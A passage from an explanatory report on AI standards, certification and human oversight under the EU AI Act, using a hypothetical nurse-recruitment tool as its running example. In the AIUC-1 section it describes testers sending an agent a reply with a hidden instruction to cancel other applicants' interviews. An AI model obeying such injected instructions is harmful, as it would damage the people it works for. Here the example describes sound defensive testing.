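| TC260 | Under seven months for the 2024 document | Committee members and the regulator; the public may comment | Strong in practice, because the regulator relies on it |
| Private consortia | New versions every few months | Mainly members | None unless a law or contract adopts the standard |

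A European standard can refer to a test that a consortium maintains in two ways, but neither satisfactorily combines the standard's legal weight with the consortium's speed. If the reference is dated, only that edition counts, and the test goes out of date. If it is undated, the latest edition applies automatically, so the consortium's members could change what counts as compliance every quarter without a public enquiry. A dated reference seems better for something like Larkfield's career-break test, because fair treatment of nurses does not change every three months and the drafters could issue a new test set when developers have learned the old one.

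### Who writes the European rules

The membership of JTC 21 is controversial because the European route has the strongest legal effect of those open to private drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, argues that large companies, especially big technology companies, dominate the committee. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports that 23 (16%) of the roughly 144 representatives in the group's sample came from academia and 13 (9%) from civil society.

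The Commission cites a different count, based on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent to the experts in March 2025. The questionnaire covered their nationality, gender and the interests they represent. According to the Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of the experts.

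The two counts may be compatible. If academics and civil society make up 25% of the committee, and public authorities and independents slightly more than another 25%, the Commission's figure is right. Much then depends on who the independents are, since a retired professor and a consultant with three technology companies as clients could both describe themselves as independent. This is why Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose their clients.

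Outsiders cannot easily check the survey figures that the Commission uses to defend the committee's balance, because the results are on an online platform that requires a personal login. The platform's list of JTC 21 members names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

Even a reliable headcount would be a poor measure of influence. An expert whose employer pays for every meeting can take on the drafting, while a volunteer from a charity may manage one meeting in four. The EU tries to reduce this difference by funding organisations that represent less well-resourced groups. It gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer organisation ANEC, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), while Small Business Standards received €1.65 million. These sums cover all their work on standards,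 of which AI is only a part. All four follow JTC 21, but ECOS does not seem to take an active part in the technical discussions. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

The committee has good reason to include many industry experts. Writing a reproducible test takes technical knowledge, much of which is in companies, and a standard protects nobody if developers cannot apply it. The Commission uses this argument against Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to copy the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. The argument is a strong objection to banning conflicts of interest but a weak one to disclosing them, because JTC 21 could publish its members' employers and clients without removing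 anyone from the committee.

### The two judgments and the Ombudsman's inquiry

The case for disclosure rests largely on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building, and the dispute depended on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it could interpret the standard because harmonised standards are part of EU law, even though private organisations write them. It also stressed that the Commission must monitor the drafting in detail and check the final text before citing it.

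Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four standards related to toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell these documents. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in being able to read the law that applies to them.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards on request once the Official Journal has cited them, a condition EN 18286 has met since October 2026. But it argues that drafts, minutes and members' contributions have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. On this reading, the public gains a right of access only when it is too late to influence the text. Anyone can read the draft during the enquiry, but the enquiry does not reveal who argued for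 "should consider" or whom they worked for.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to ensure that the public could see the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents. The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that minutes and lists of participants exist, but that only those involved in the work may see them. In September 2025 Anjinho opened an inquiry with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told the group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it, a position Anjinho found "difficult to reconcile with recent case law".

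In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail, but maintained that the technical content is the standards bodies' responsibility. It also repeated that it had held no documents showing the experts' affiliations when the group asked for them, which may be accurate, since even the platform does not record their employers. The Commission said that it does not receive the minutes directly, but five officials in the unit that supervises the AI Act can log in to JTC 21's folders. It also obtained documents from the standards bodies when Anjinho wanted to inspect them, so it can get at least some of this information if it asks.

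In a second letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, sent in April 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho noted that the Court had ruled only on finished and approved standards. The Court had not decided whether the same public interest could justify releasing agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply of the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a non-binding request that the Commission make sure the standards bodies work more openly. Anjinho therefore considered the process too closed, even though the Commission had broken no rule of good administration.

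CEN and CENELEC already publish more about their AI work than is usual for them. JTC 21 has a public website, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which has about 500 subscribers, reports on the committee's work. But a newsletter does not replace a list of members, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who said what in a meeting without consent, unless the official minutes record it.

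A change in the law could go further than the Ombudsman's request. In 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and reports that it adds requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and several of the companion standards may be finished before they do.

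## Certifying an AI system or the company behind it

Larkfield can get a certificate without waiting for the remaining European standards. Certification bodies already audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001, and a start-up certifies AI agents under its own standard, AIUC-1. The AI Act will require Larkfield to check its recruitment tool, but that check does not produce a certificate. A hospital that confuses these procedures could easily believe, mistakenly, that somebody has tested the tool's rankings.

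### An ISO/IEC 42001 audit

Larkfield first writes down the scope of its management system, for example "development and support of recruitment software, Dublin office". It also draws up a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen from the standard's annex and explains why it left out the others. The certification body uses the scope and the number of staff to work out how many days the audit will take. Larkfield has a reason to keep the scope narrow, because a smaller audit costs less and fewer things can go wrong.

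Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that stage 1 of the audit focuses on documents and the design of the management system, and stage 2 on whether the system works in practice. In stage 1 the auditor reads Larkfield's AI policy, its risk assessment, its latest internal audit and its analysis of how the tool could affect applicants. If Larkfield has never done an internal audit, the auditor will probably postpone stage 2 until it has. In stage 2 the auditor visits the office, interviews staff and follows individual decisions through the records. A developer might have to show who approved the March release, which tests the release failed and what the company did about the failures.

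The auditor cannot read everything. Suppose Larkfield's log contains 60 complaints, and the company mishandled three of them. An auditor who picks six at random has a 72% chance of seeing none of the three. Experienced auditors improve these odds by looking for complaints that stayed open suspiciously long, but a clean report still means only that they found nothing wrong in what they sampled. Auditors may also sample offices. Under IAF's rules for companies with many similar sites, the usual minimum for a first audit is the square root of the number of sites, so a company with 25 sales offices could get a certificate for all of them after visits to five and the head office.

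Auditors grade each nonconformity they find as minor or major. One late reply to a complaint would be minor, and Larkfield could get its certificate by presenting an acceptable plan to correct it. If Larkfield had never analysed the tool's effects on applicants, that would be major, because it casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to verify that the company has corrected a major nonconformity before it issues the certificate. If the body cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2.

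Someone at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit of part of the system at least once each calendar year, with the first within 12 months of the decision. It audits the whole system again for renewal before the certificate expires. If Larkfield updates its tool every month, about a dozen versions will reach hospitals between visits, so the certificate's value depends on Larkfield's own procedure for checking updates.

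### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

For a recruitment tool, the provider follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the Act. Larkfield verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to check that the tool meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. It also checks that its design process and post-sale monitoring match the documentation. Larkfield then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

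Larkfield's engineers know the tool better than any outsider would, and they can examine all of it. But they didn't think of career breaks when they built it, so they are unlikely to think of them when they assess it.

Annex VII requires an assessment by a notified body. Providers of biometric systems may choose between the two annexes if they have applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, for the requirements on the system. They must use Annex VII if the standards do not exist or they have applied only part of them. EN 18286 does not cover risk management, human oversight or accuracy, so a biometric provider that relied on it alone would need a notified body. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. AI in products such as medical devices generally follows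 the procedure in the law on those products.

Suppose a company sells a system that identifies banned supporters in a stadium crowd by their faces. Under Annex VII, the notified body assesses the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data. The notified body must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only if this is necessary and it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying conformity. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again.

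An Annex VII certificate for a system on the Act's Annex III list, which includes biometrics and recruitment, lasts at most four years. The notified body can extend it for up to four more years after a reassessment. For AI in regulated products, the limit is five years. The notified body periodically audits the quality management system and may test the product again. Larkfield's declaration has no expiry date, but the company must keep it up to date.

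Either kind of provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose it assessed the system for. Larkfield's monthly retraining does not count if the company described it and its limits in the original documentation. Selling the same tool to rank employees for redundancy would count, because the purpose is new.

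An unplanned switch to a different language model is harder to classify. It counts as a substantial change if it affects compliance, but Larkfield can find that out only by repeating much of the original assessment. The definition also gives providers a reason to describe their future plans as broadly as possible. If a customer such as the hospital group retrains the tool on its own past hires and the change is substantial, the Act treats the customer as the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

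### A self-assessed emotion-recognition system

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) documents, from start to finish, a self-assessment of the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam films the viewer's face and the on-screen story changes with the viewer's emotions. The researchers used a questionnaire from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed only reliability and fairness for lack of time, although other dimensions also carried medium risk.

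Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt it. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right 54% of the time, which looked acceptable for a choice among four emotions. Their tests showed that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, close to the 25% it would have had if it had divided its confidence equally among the four. The documentation had recorded accuracy but not confidence. The training images also had no information on age, race or gender, so nobody could have assessed fairness.

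Autischer and colleagues then built a larger model, added a third set of images, labelled the faces by demographic group and simulated bad lighting and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the assessment's minimum of 60%, and average confidence rose to 79%. The model was right for 70% of women and 66% of men. The largest gap between racial groups was just under 8 percentage points, which the researchers considered acceptable. They concluded that the system met the questionnaire's criteria for both dimensions.

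The team makes a good case that testing finds faults that don't show up in documents, though it studied only one system. The system's pass is less convincing. The two accuracy figures come from different collections of images, so some of the improvement may be due to easier pictures. If the 79% confidence figure is an average over all answers, the new model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by about ten points, which is a separate reliability problem. Accuracy was only 46% for people aged 70 and over, against more than 68% for everyone younger. The team did not fix this because it could not find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience, but it acknowledged that the gap would have to close before certification for other uses. The people who built the model also decided which of its faults mattered, though an outside assessor might have accepted their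 reasoning.

The assessment fell well short of legal conformity. Fraunhofer completed the questionnaire before the AI Act was final, and the questionnaire is not a harmonised standard, so passing it gives no presumption of conformity. The team had not set up the quality management system or the post-launch monitoring that the Act requires, and it did not carry out the formal procedure that ends in an EU declaration. Self-assessment may not have been an option, because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics, and a provider of such a system must go to a notified body if there are no harmonised standards for its requirements. No assessment would make the system legal in workplaces or schools, where the Act has banned emotion recognition since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

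### AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents

Suppose Larkfield adds an agent that emails shortlisted nurses, reads their replies and books their interviews. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask how Larkfield manages the agent's risks, but would not normally send the agent a malicious email to test its response. AIUC-1 is meant to cover this kind of testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) owns AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC launched publicly in 2025 with $15 million from investors and planned to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents.

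The standard has more than 50 controls in six domains: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, illustrates the evidence for a control with a company that worries its agent will issue refunds without permission. The company shows the assessor the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits and the log of the agent's actions. A tester then tries to make the agent break the rules. For Larkfield, the tester might pose as a nurse and send a reply containing a hidden instruction to cancel everyone else's interview.

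According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), an AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months, and the company must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. The tests draw on a library of more than 5,000 attack scenarios, though many of these are variants of the same attack. In its quarterly revision of January 2026, AIUC changed dozens of the standard's requirements and added controls for agents that speak. Mindgard, which sells testing tools for agents, points out that AIUC has published no procedure for companies that fail a quarterly test, so a customer cannot tell how long a failing agent would stay certified.

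Quarterly attacks on the product are an improvement on a yearly review of the records, but they would not necessarily find the career-break fault. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, bias belongs to the society domain, where a company can satisfy the controls with documents alone.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is more concerned about who controls the scheme. Outside accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, but AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1. It also writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that hold them. The applicant picks its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. Because the standard does not define "AI agent", the applicant also decides what counts as one and which one to submit.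 AIUC could easily fix this by adding the definition it proposed to the Financial Stability Board.

Mindgard says the auditor does the testing, while Zeltser says AIUC does. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* supports Zeltser's account, because BSI, a British certification body, offers only the audit of operational controls. BSI also advertises that three accreditation bodies have approved it for ISO/IEC 42001, but those approvals do not cover AIUC-1. The number of approved auditors is growing. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced in November that it had become one.

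Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents cause losses. This is reasonable, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds. Mindgard reports that a partner insurer pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on the losses. The incentive also works only for customers who buy the insurance and for harm that leads to a claim, and a nurse who never learns that an agent cancelled her interview will not file one.

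AIUC has since found a partner with much more experience of supervising auditors. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint certification with AIUC. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). EisnerAmper, a firm that helped to develop it, calls it "SOC 2 + AIUC-1" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. SOC 2 is the AICPA's existing framework for reports on a service company's general controls. The certification is still being piloted and, according to Journal of Accountancy, should launch fully in early 2027. It will answer the criticism only if somebody other than AIUC approves the auditors and checks the technical tests.

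### Reading the scope of a certificate

The procedures differ in what they cover and how long the result lasts:

| | What it covers | Who decides | How long it lasts | Checks in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A management system | Certification body | Three years | Surveillance audit at least once a year |
| Annex VI declaration | A high-risk AI system and the provider's quality management | The provider | No fixed term | The provider's own monitoring |
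| Annex VII certificate | A high-risk AI system and the provider's quality management | Notified body | Up to four years for biometrics | Periodic audits, sometimes tests |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and the controls around it | AIUC | Twelve months | Technical tests every quarter |

Companies rarely advertise these limits. In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was "the first of the Big Four to achieve AIUC-1 certification". The certificate covers one AI platform, aIQ Capture, which KPMG's American firm developed. The platform went through more than 900 technical tests. The announcement names the platform, but someone who remembers only the headline could assume that the certificate covers whatever AI their own KPMG auditor uses, even in another country.

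Public registers can encourage the same mistake. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that helped to develop AIUC-1, runs a register of technology companies and their security controls. Since June 2026, a listed company with a certified agent has been able to add an AIUC-1 trustmark to its entry. According to Cloud Security Alliance (2026), this will help customers to judge the trustworthiness of "a provider's AI agents". But the trustmark appears on the company's entry even though the tests concern a particular agent. If Larkfield certified its interview-booking agent and displayed the mark, a hospital might well think the mark also covered the CV-ranking tool.

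A certificate can also become outdated before it expires. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model version, system prompt, tool, permission or group of customers should trigger at least a partial reassessment. Larkfield could make several of these changes in the week after a quarterly test. AIUC also warned that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company adequately controls the product built on it, so a certificate for the language model inside Larkfield's agent could not replace one for the agent itself.

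A buyer can find out most of this by asking the seller a few questions and insisting on documents:

- **Who issued the certificate, and who approved the issuer?** The buyer should look it up in the issuer's own register, because a PDF does not show whether the issuer has suspended it.
- **Which legal entity, offices, product and version does it cover?** "Larkfield's AI" is not an adequate answer.
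- **Which edition of the standard did the assessor use?** This matters most for AIUC-1, which can change four times during the life of one certificate.
- **Did anyone run the product, or did the assessor only read about it?** If there was a test, the buyer should ask for the conditions, the pass mark and the name of whoever chose the pass mark.
- **What did the assessor find?** A report with three minor nonconformities and their corrections is more informative than a logo.
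- **When was the last check, and what has changed since?** For AIUC-1, the buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results as well as the annual report.

Larkfield may refuse to share a full audit report because it could reveal security weaknesses or other customers' data. Larkfield could still provide the scope statement, the statement of applicability and a summary of the findings. The most important question for the hospital group to ask is whether the version it is about to buy has been tested on CVs like the ones it receives.

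## Certifying the people who operate AI systems

Suppose the hospital group buys a version of Larkfield's tool that did well in tests on nursing CVs. The recruiter still decides whether to follow the tool's rankings, so the group may want a certificate for the recruiter as well. ISO/IEC 17024 contains the rules for bodies that certify people, and ISO (2026) published the standard's third edition in March.

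### From job analysis to renewal

A certification body has to start from a particular job, because "working with AI" is too vague to test. In its draft of the new ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people, ISO (2025) called for a job or practice analysis that identifies the tasks, the competence each one needs and the right way to assess that competence. The draft required experts in the job to take part and did not allow any interest group to dominate. PJLA's *New 17024* (2026), a presentation from an American accreditation body, describes these core concepts as unchanged but more explicit in the final edition.

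The standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", so reciting facts is not enough. An analysis of the recruiter's job might produce this list:

| Task | Competence | Examination |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the tool suits a vacancy | Knowing what the tool can and cannot do | Written questions |
| Compare the rankings with the CVs | Recognising a good nurse whom the tool ranked too low | Exercise with planted errors |
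| Override a ranking | Using the controls and justifying the decision | Observed exercise |
| Report a suspected fault | Noticing when several odd rankings form a pattern | Case study and interview |

The analysts could easily miss the most important part of the second task, which is looking for wrongly rejected nurses. Recruiters read the top 2,000 CVs and ignore the other 8,000, so analysts who only watch them work would write an examination on reading the top 2,000. A recruiter could then pass it without ever checking the rest.

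The draft also separates teaching from examining. Whoever decides on a certificate must not have trained or examined the candidate, and the certification body must not suggest that buying a particular course makes the certificate easier to get. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, does not let its instructors see the examination questions, to keep teaching and examining separate, according to its *Certification FAQs*.

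Certificates expire, and the certification body has to justify the interval between renewals, based on factors such as changes in technology and the harm an incompetent person could do. Larkfield updates its tool every month, so a recruiter who passed three years ago may have learned to recognise faults that no longer exist. At renewal, the body can use another examination, interviews, work records or evidence of further training.

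### Setting the pass mark

Many professional examinations use the Angoff method to set the pass mark. Each judge imagines a barely competent candidate and estimates that person's chance of answering each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the judges' average estimates for each question, as Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*.

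Suppose the recruiters' written paper has ten questions. For one of them, three judges estimate chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, which average 0.60. The averages for all ten questions are:

0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.75 + 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.50 + 0.45 = 6.80

A barely competent recruiter would therefore score 6.8 on average. Scores are whole numbers, so the pass mark is 7. A harder exam would have a lower pass mark, which is fairer than requiring 70% every time.

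Ten questions are too few for a reliable decision, though. If the answers are independent, a recruiter who exactly matches the judges' estimates has about a 60% chance of passing, and could pass one month and fail the next. A longer exam would not make this borderline recruiter's result much more predictable, but it would reduce mistakes about clearly good or clearly bad candidates.

The judges' estimates are also unreliable. *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination* calls it "practically impossible" to estimate a minimally acceptable person's chance of answering each question correctly. In *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026), ten lecturers rated 120 questions after two hours of training. Their pass marks ranged from 59% to 81%, with a mean of 69%. On the recruiters'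 paper, the most lenient of these lecturers would have required six correct answers and the strictest nine.

Averaging over more judges makes the pass mark more stable. Kassab and colleagues estimated that using 20 judges would raise the reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.85. Five AI models also produced a mean pass mark of 69%, and their estimates were closer to one another than the lecturers' were. But a panel can agree closely on the wrong mark, and the method does not show whether people who pass do the job safely.

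### Flight tests and multiple-choice papers

Licensing for drone pilots covers practical skill as well as knowledge. Under EU rules for "standard scenarios" (flights under preset conditions), a pilot needs both a theory certificate and proof of practical skill training, according to *Are all remote pilots in the 'specific' category required to train* from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA. The theory certificate lasts five years. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority has required a practical flight test for its general certificate, according to its *GVC Fixed Wing & Multirotor*.

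The CAA is replacing that certificate. *RPC-L1 and the New UK Baseline for Specific Category VLOS*, by the pilot-training company Coptrz, reports that holders of the new certificate must have flown at least two hours in the last 90 days. A similar rule would make sense for people who oversee AI, because a recruiter, for example, gets little practice at catching obvious mistakes if the tool rarely makes them.

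Safety drivers have a job closer to the recruiter's, because they watch an automated vehicle during road tests and take over when it makes a mistake. California's 2018 rules for such tests required manufacturers to train their drivers behind the wheel, including in how to recover from hazardous situations. The training was practical, but the manufacturer provided it and vouched for the result, so it was not third-party certification.

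The best-known AI certificates rely more on knowledge:

| Certificate | Intended holder | Route to the certificate | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Someone who applies IEEE's ethics framework at work | One year's experience, a course and an examination | After three years |
| IAPP's AIGP | AI governance professional | 100 multiple-choice questions | Continuing education and a fee or membership |
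| ISACA's AAIA | Qualified auditor | 90 multiple-choice questions and an existing audit credential | Every three years, through continuing education |

The course from IEEE, an engineering association, covers accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) includes a sample question on when an AI system is explainable. The correct answer is that people can understand its input, output and functioning. The recruiter could answer this correctly and still overlook the nurses with career breaks. Peh and colleagues likewise distinguish knowing that chatbots invent facts from catching an invented fact under time pressure.

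Multiple-choice questions are more reasonable for the people these certificates are for. An AI governance manager has to know the law, and IAPP also uses case studies. ISACA's *Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) Exam Candidate Guide* is for auditors who have already earned another credential. The hospital group would be wrong only to treat either certificate as proof that a recruiter can spot bad rankings.

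Anyone relying on a certificate should also check whether it is accredited. According to IAPP's *Certification Candidate Handbook* (2025), the American accreditation body ANAB had accredited four of IAPP's privacy certificates under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for bodies that certify people. ANAB had not accredited the AIGP, IAPP's AI governance certificate, although IAPP says it follows the same policies for both. TRECCERT, another certifier, announced that ANAB had accredited its certificates for people who work with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Accreditation gives some assurance that an examination is fair and secure, but the examination can still test mainly knowledge rather than practical skill.

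### A practical examination for recruiters

A practical examination could give each recruiter 100 ranked CVs, 25 of which the examiners have deliberately put in the wrong place. Counting the errors that a recruiter finds is not enough, because someone who objects to every ranking would find them all. Peh and colleagues therefore propose a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The score d′ equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of wrong rankings that the recruiter flags, F is the share of correct rankings that the recruiter flags by mistake, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. One recruiter flags 21 of the 25 wrong rankings (84%) and 12 of the 75 correct ones (16%), which gives a d′ of about 2.0. Another flags 23 of the wrong rankings (92%) but also 54 of the correct ones (72%), which gives a d′ of about 0.8. The second recruiter caught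 more errors but was much worse at telling wrong rankings from correct ones.

If candidates may use an AI assistant during the examination, the assistant might do the work for them. Peh and colleagues define a question's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the question and copying the reply. With a floor of c, a test needs (1 + c)/(1 − c) times as many questions as it would with no floor to measure candidates at the questions' level of difficulty with the same precision. If copying works half the time, the test needs three times as many questions. In trials of the grading for their own test, one plain copier in 155 reached the passing standard. This is good evidence that the test is hard to pass by copying, but Peh and colleagues still have to show that people who pass do better work.

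### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act does not require the recruiter to hold a certificate. Article 14 requires Larkfield to design its high-risk tool so that a person can oversee it effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

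Article 26 separately requires the hospital group, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act does not define a level of competence or prescribe an examination, so the hospital group could train its recruiters itself. Recruiters also need authority because their training is of little use if managers discourage them from overriding the system.

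Article 4, which is not limited to high-risk systems, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened this duty. Companies must now "support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's experience and the setting, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The amendments did not change Articles 14 and 26, so the hospital group must still find competent overseers once the high-risk rules apply.

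### Whether training helps people catch errors

Experiments showing that trained overseers catch more errors would strengthen the case for compulsory training, but the available evidence is less direct and mostly concerns why people miss errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Training might change operators' attitudes, but it would not make corrections easier to enter. If a recruiter needs five minutes to override an AI ranking of candidates but only one click to accept it, simplifying the screen could do more to get errors corrected than a day of training.

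Expertise in the work may also help overseers avoid automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many participants in the other studies were online workers with no stake in the task or knowledge of it. This suggests that the hospital group should choose overseers who know nursing. But experts differ from online workers in motivation as well as knowledge, and the studies used different tasks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of expertise.

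Neither result establishes how much a course would help. The hospital group could test this by training a random half of its recruiters and, a few months later, giving all of them the same rankings with planted errors. A higher d′ in the trained half would show that the course worked, but if they merely flagged more rankings of every kind, it only made them more suspicious.

### When the system is faster or more capable

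Some critics of human oversight would consider even a successful trial irrelevant, because no amount of training lets a person keep up with a much faster system. At two minutes per CV, checking all 10,000 applications would take 333 hours. Larkfield's interview-booking agent could cancel hundreds of interviews before anyone read its first email.

A tool with better judgement than its operator is a harder problem than one that is only faster. Suppose a tool correctly assesses 95% of applicants and a recruiter 80%, and their errors are independent. On average, they will disagree on 23 of every 100 applicants. The tool will be right in 19 of those cases and the recruiter in four, so a recruiter who overrides the tool at every disagreement makes the results worse. Even if training raised the recruiter's accuracy to 90%, the tool would still be right in about two-thirds of disagreements.

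The hospital group can respond by changing the task. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises research on people who work with automated advice. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation makes them less likely to over-rely on it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

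This approach works well for the career-break fault. A recruiter may be worse than the tool at ranking 10,000 nurses, but can easily spot a fault if adding a gap to a CV moves it from 1,500th to 6,000th place. The recruiter could also read a random 100 of the 8,000 rejected CVs, without seeing their ranks, in less than three and a half hours. If 5% of the rejected applicants deserved an interview, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of them. For the booking agent, the hospital group could hold every cancellation until a person approved it.

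These changes would give the recruiter a different job, so the certification body would have to repeat its job analysis and test recruiters on sampling and comparison as well as on reading CVs. The changes also slow the work down and depend on finding something that a person can check more easily than the whole task. Training overseers better would add little protection against a system whose errors look correct even to an expert with plenty of time.

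## Choosing, paying and supervising the assessors

A certificate for a screening tool, or for the recruiter who uses it, is only as reliable as the assessor behind it. The company under assessment usually picks its assessor, as under AIUC-1, and also pays it. This can bias the assessment even without bribery, because an auditor whose contract is up for renewal has a reason to resolve a doubtful finding in the client's favor.

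### How shopping around weakens a certificate

Even honest auditors protect buyers less if a company can try one after another until its product passes. Suppose 1,000 companies each sell one AI system, and 200 of the systems are unsafe. An audit fails 80% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If every system gets one audit, 40 unsafe and 720 safe systems pass, so about 5% of certified systems are unsafe, compared with 20% of all systems.

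Now let each company try up to three auditors and show buyers only the pass. If the auditors' mistakes are independent, all three fail an unsafe system with probability 0.8³, or 51%. The other 49% of unsafe systems get a certificate, up from 20%, and so do nearly all the safe ones. About 11% of certified systems are now unsafe, although no auditor has become any less careful:

| Audit record | Unsafe systems | Safe systems | Share unsafe |
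|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the first audit | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| Fails once, then passes | 32 | 72 | 31% |
| Fails twice, then passes | 26 | 7 | 78% |
| All certified systems | 98 | 799 | 11% |

A buyer who sees only the certificate cannot tell these records apart, so requiring companies to disclose failed audits would be valuable. Banning second audits would be cruder, because it would leave 80 safe systems without a certificate.

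Auditors who use the same test tend to miss the same faults, so a company gains less from trying a second auditor than it would if their mistakes were independent. But once an auditor is known to be lenient, a company with an unsafe product can go there first, and it will have no failed audits to disclose.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system whose rules looked strict. Plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report. But the plants hired the auditors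 and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected about half of them for a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
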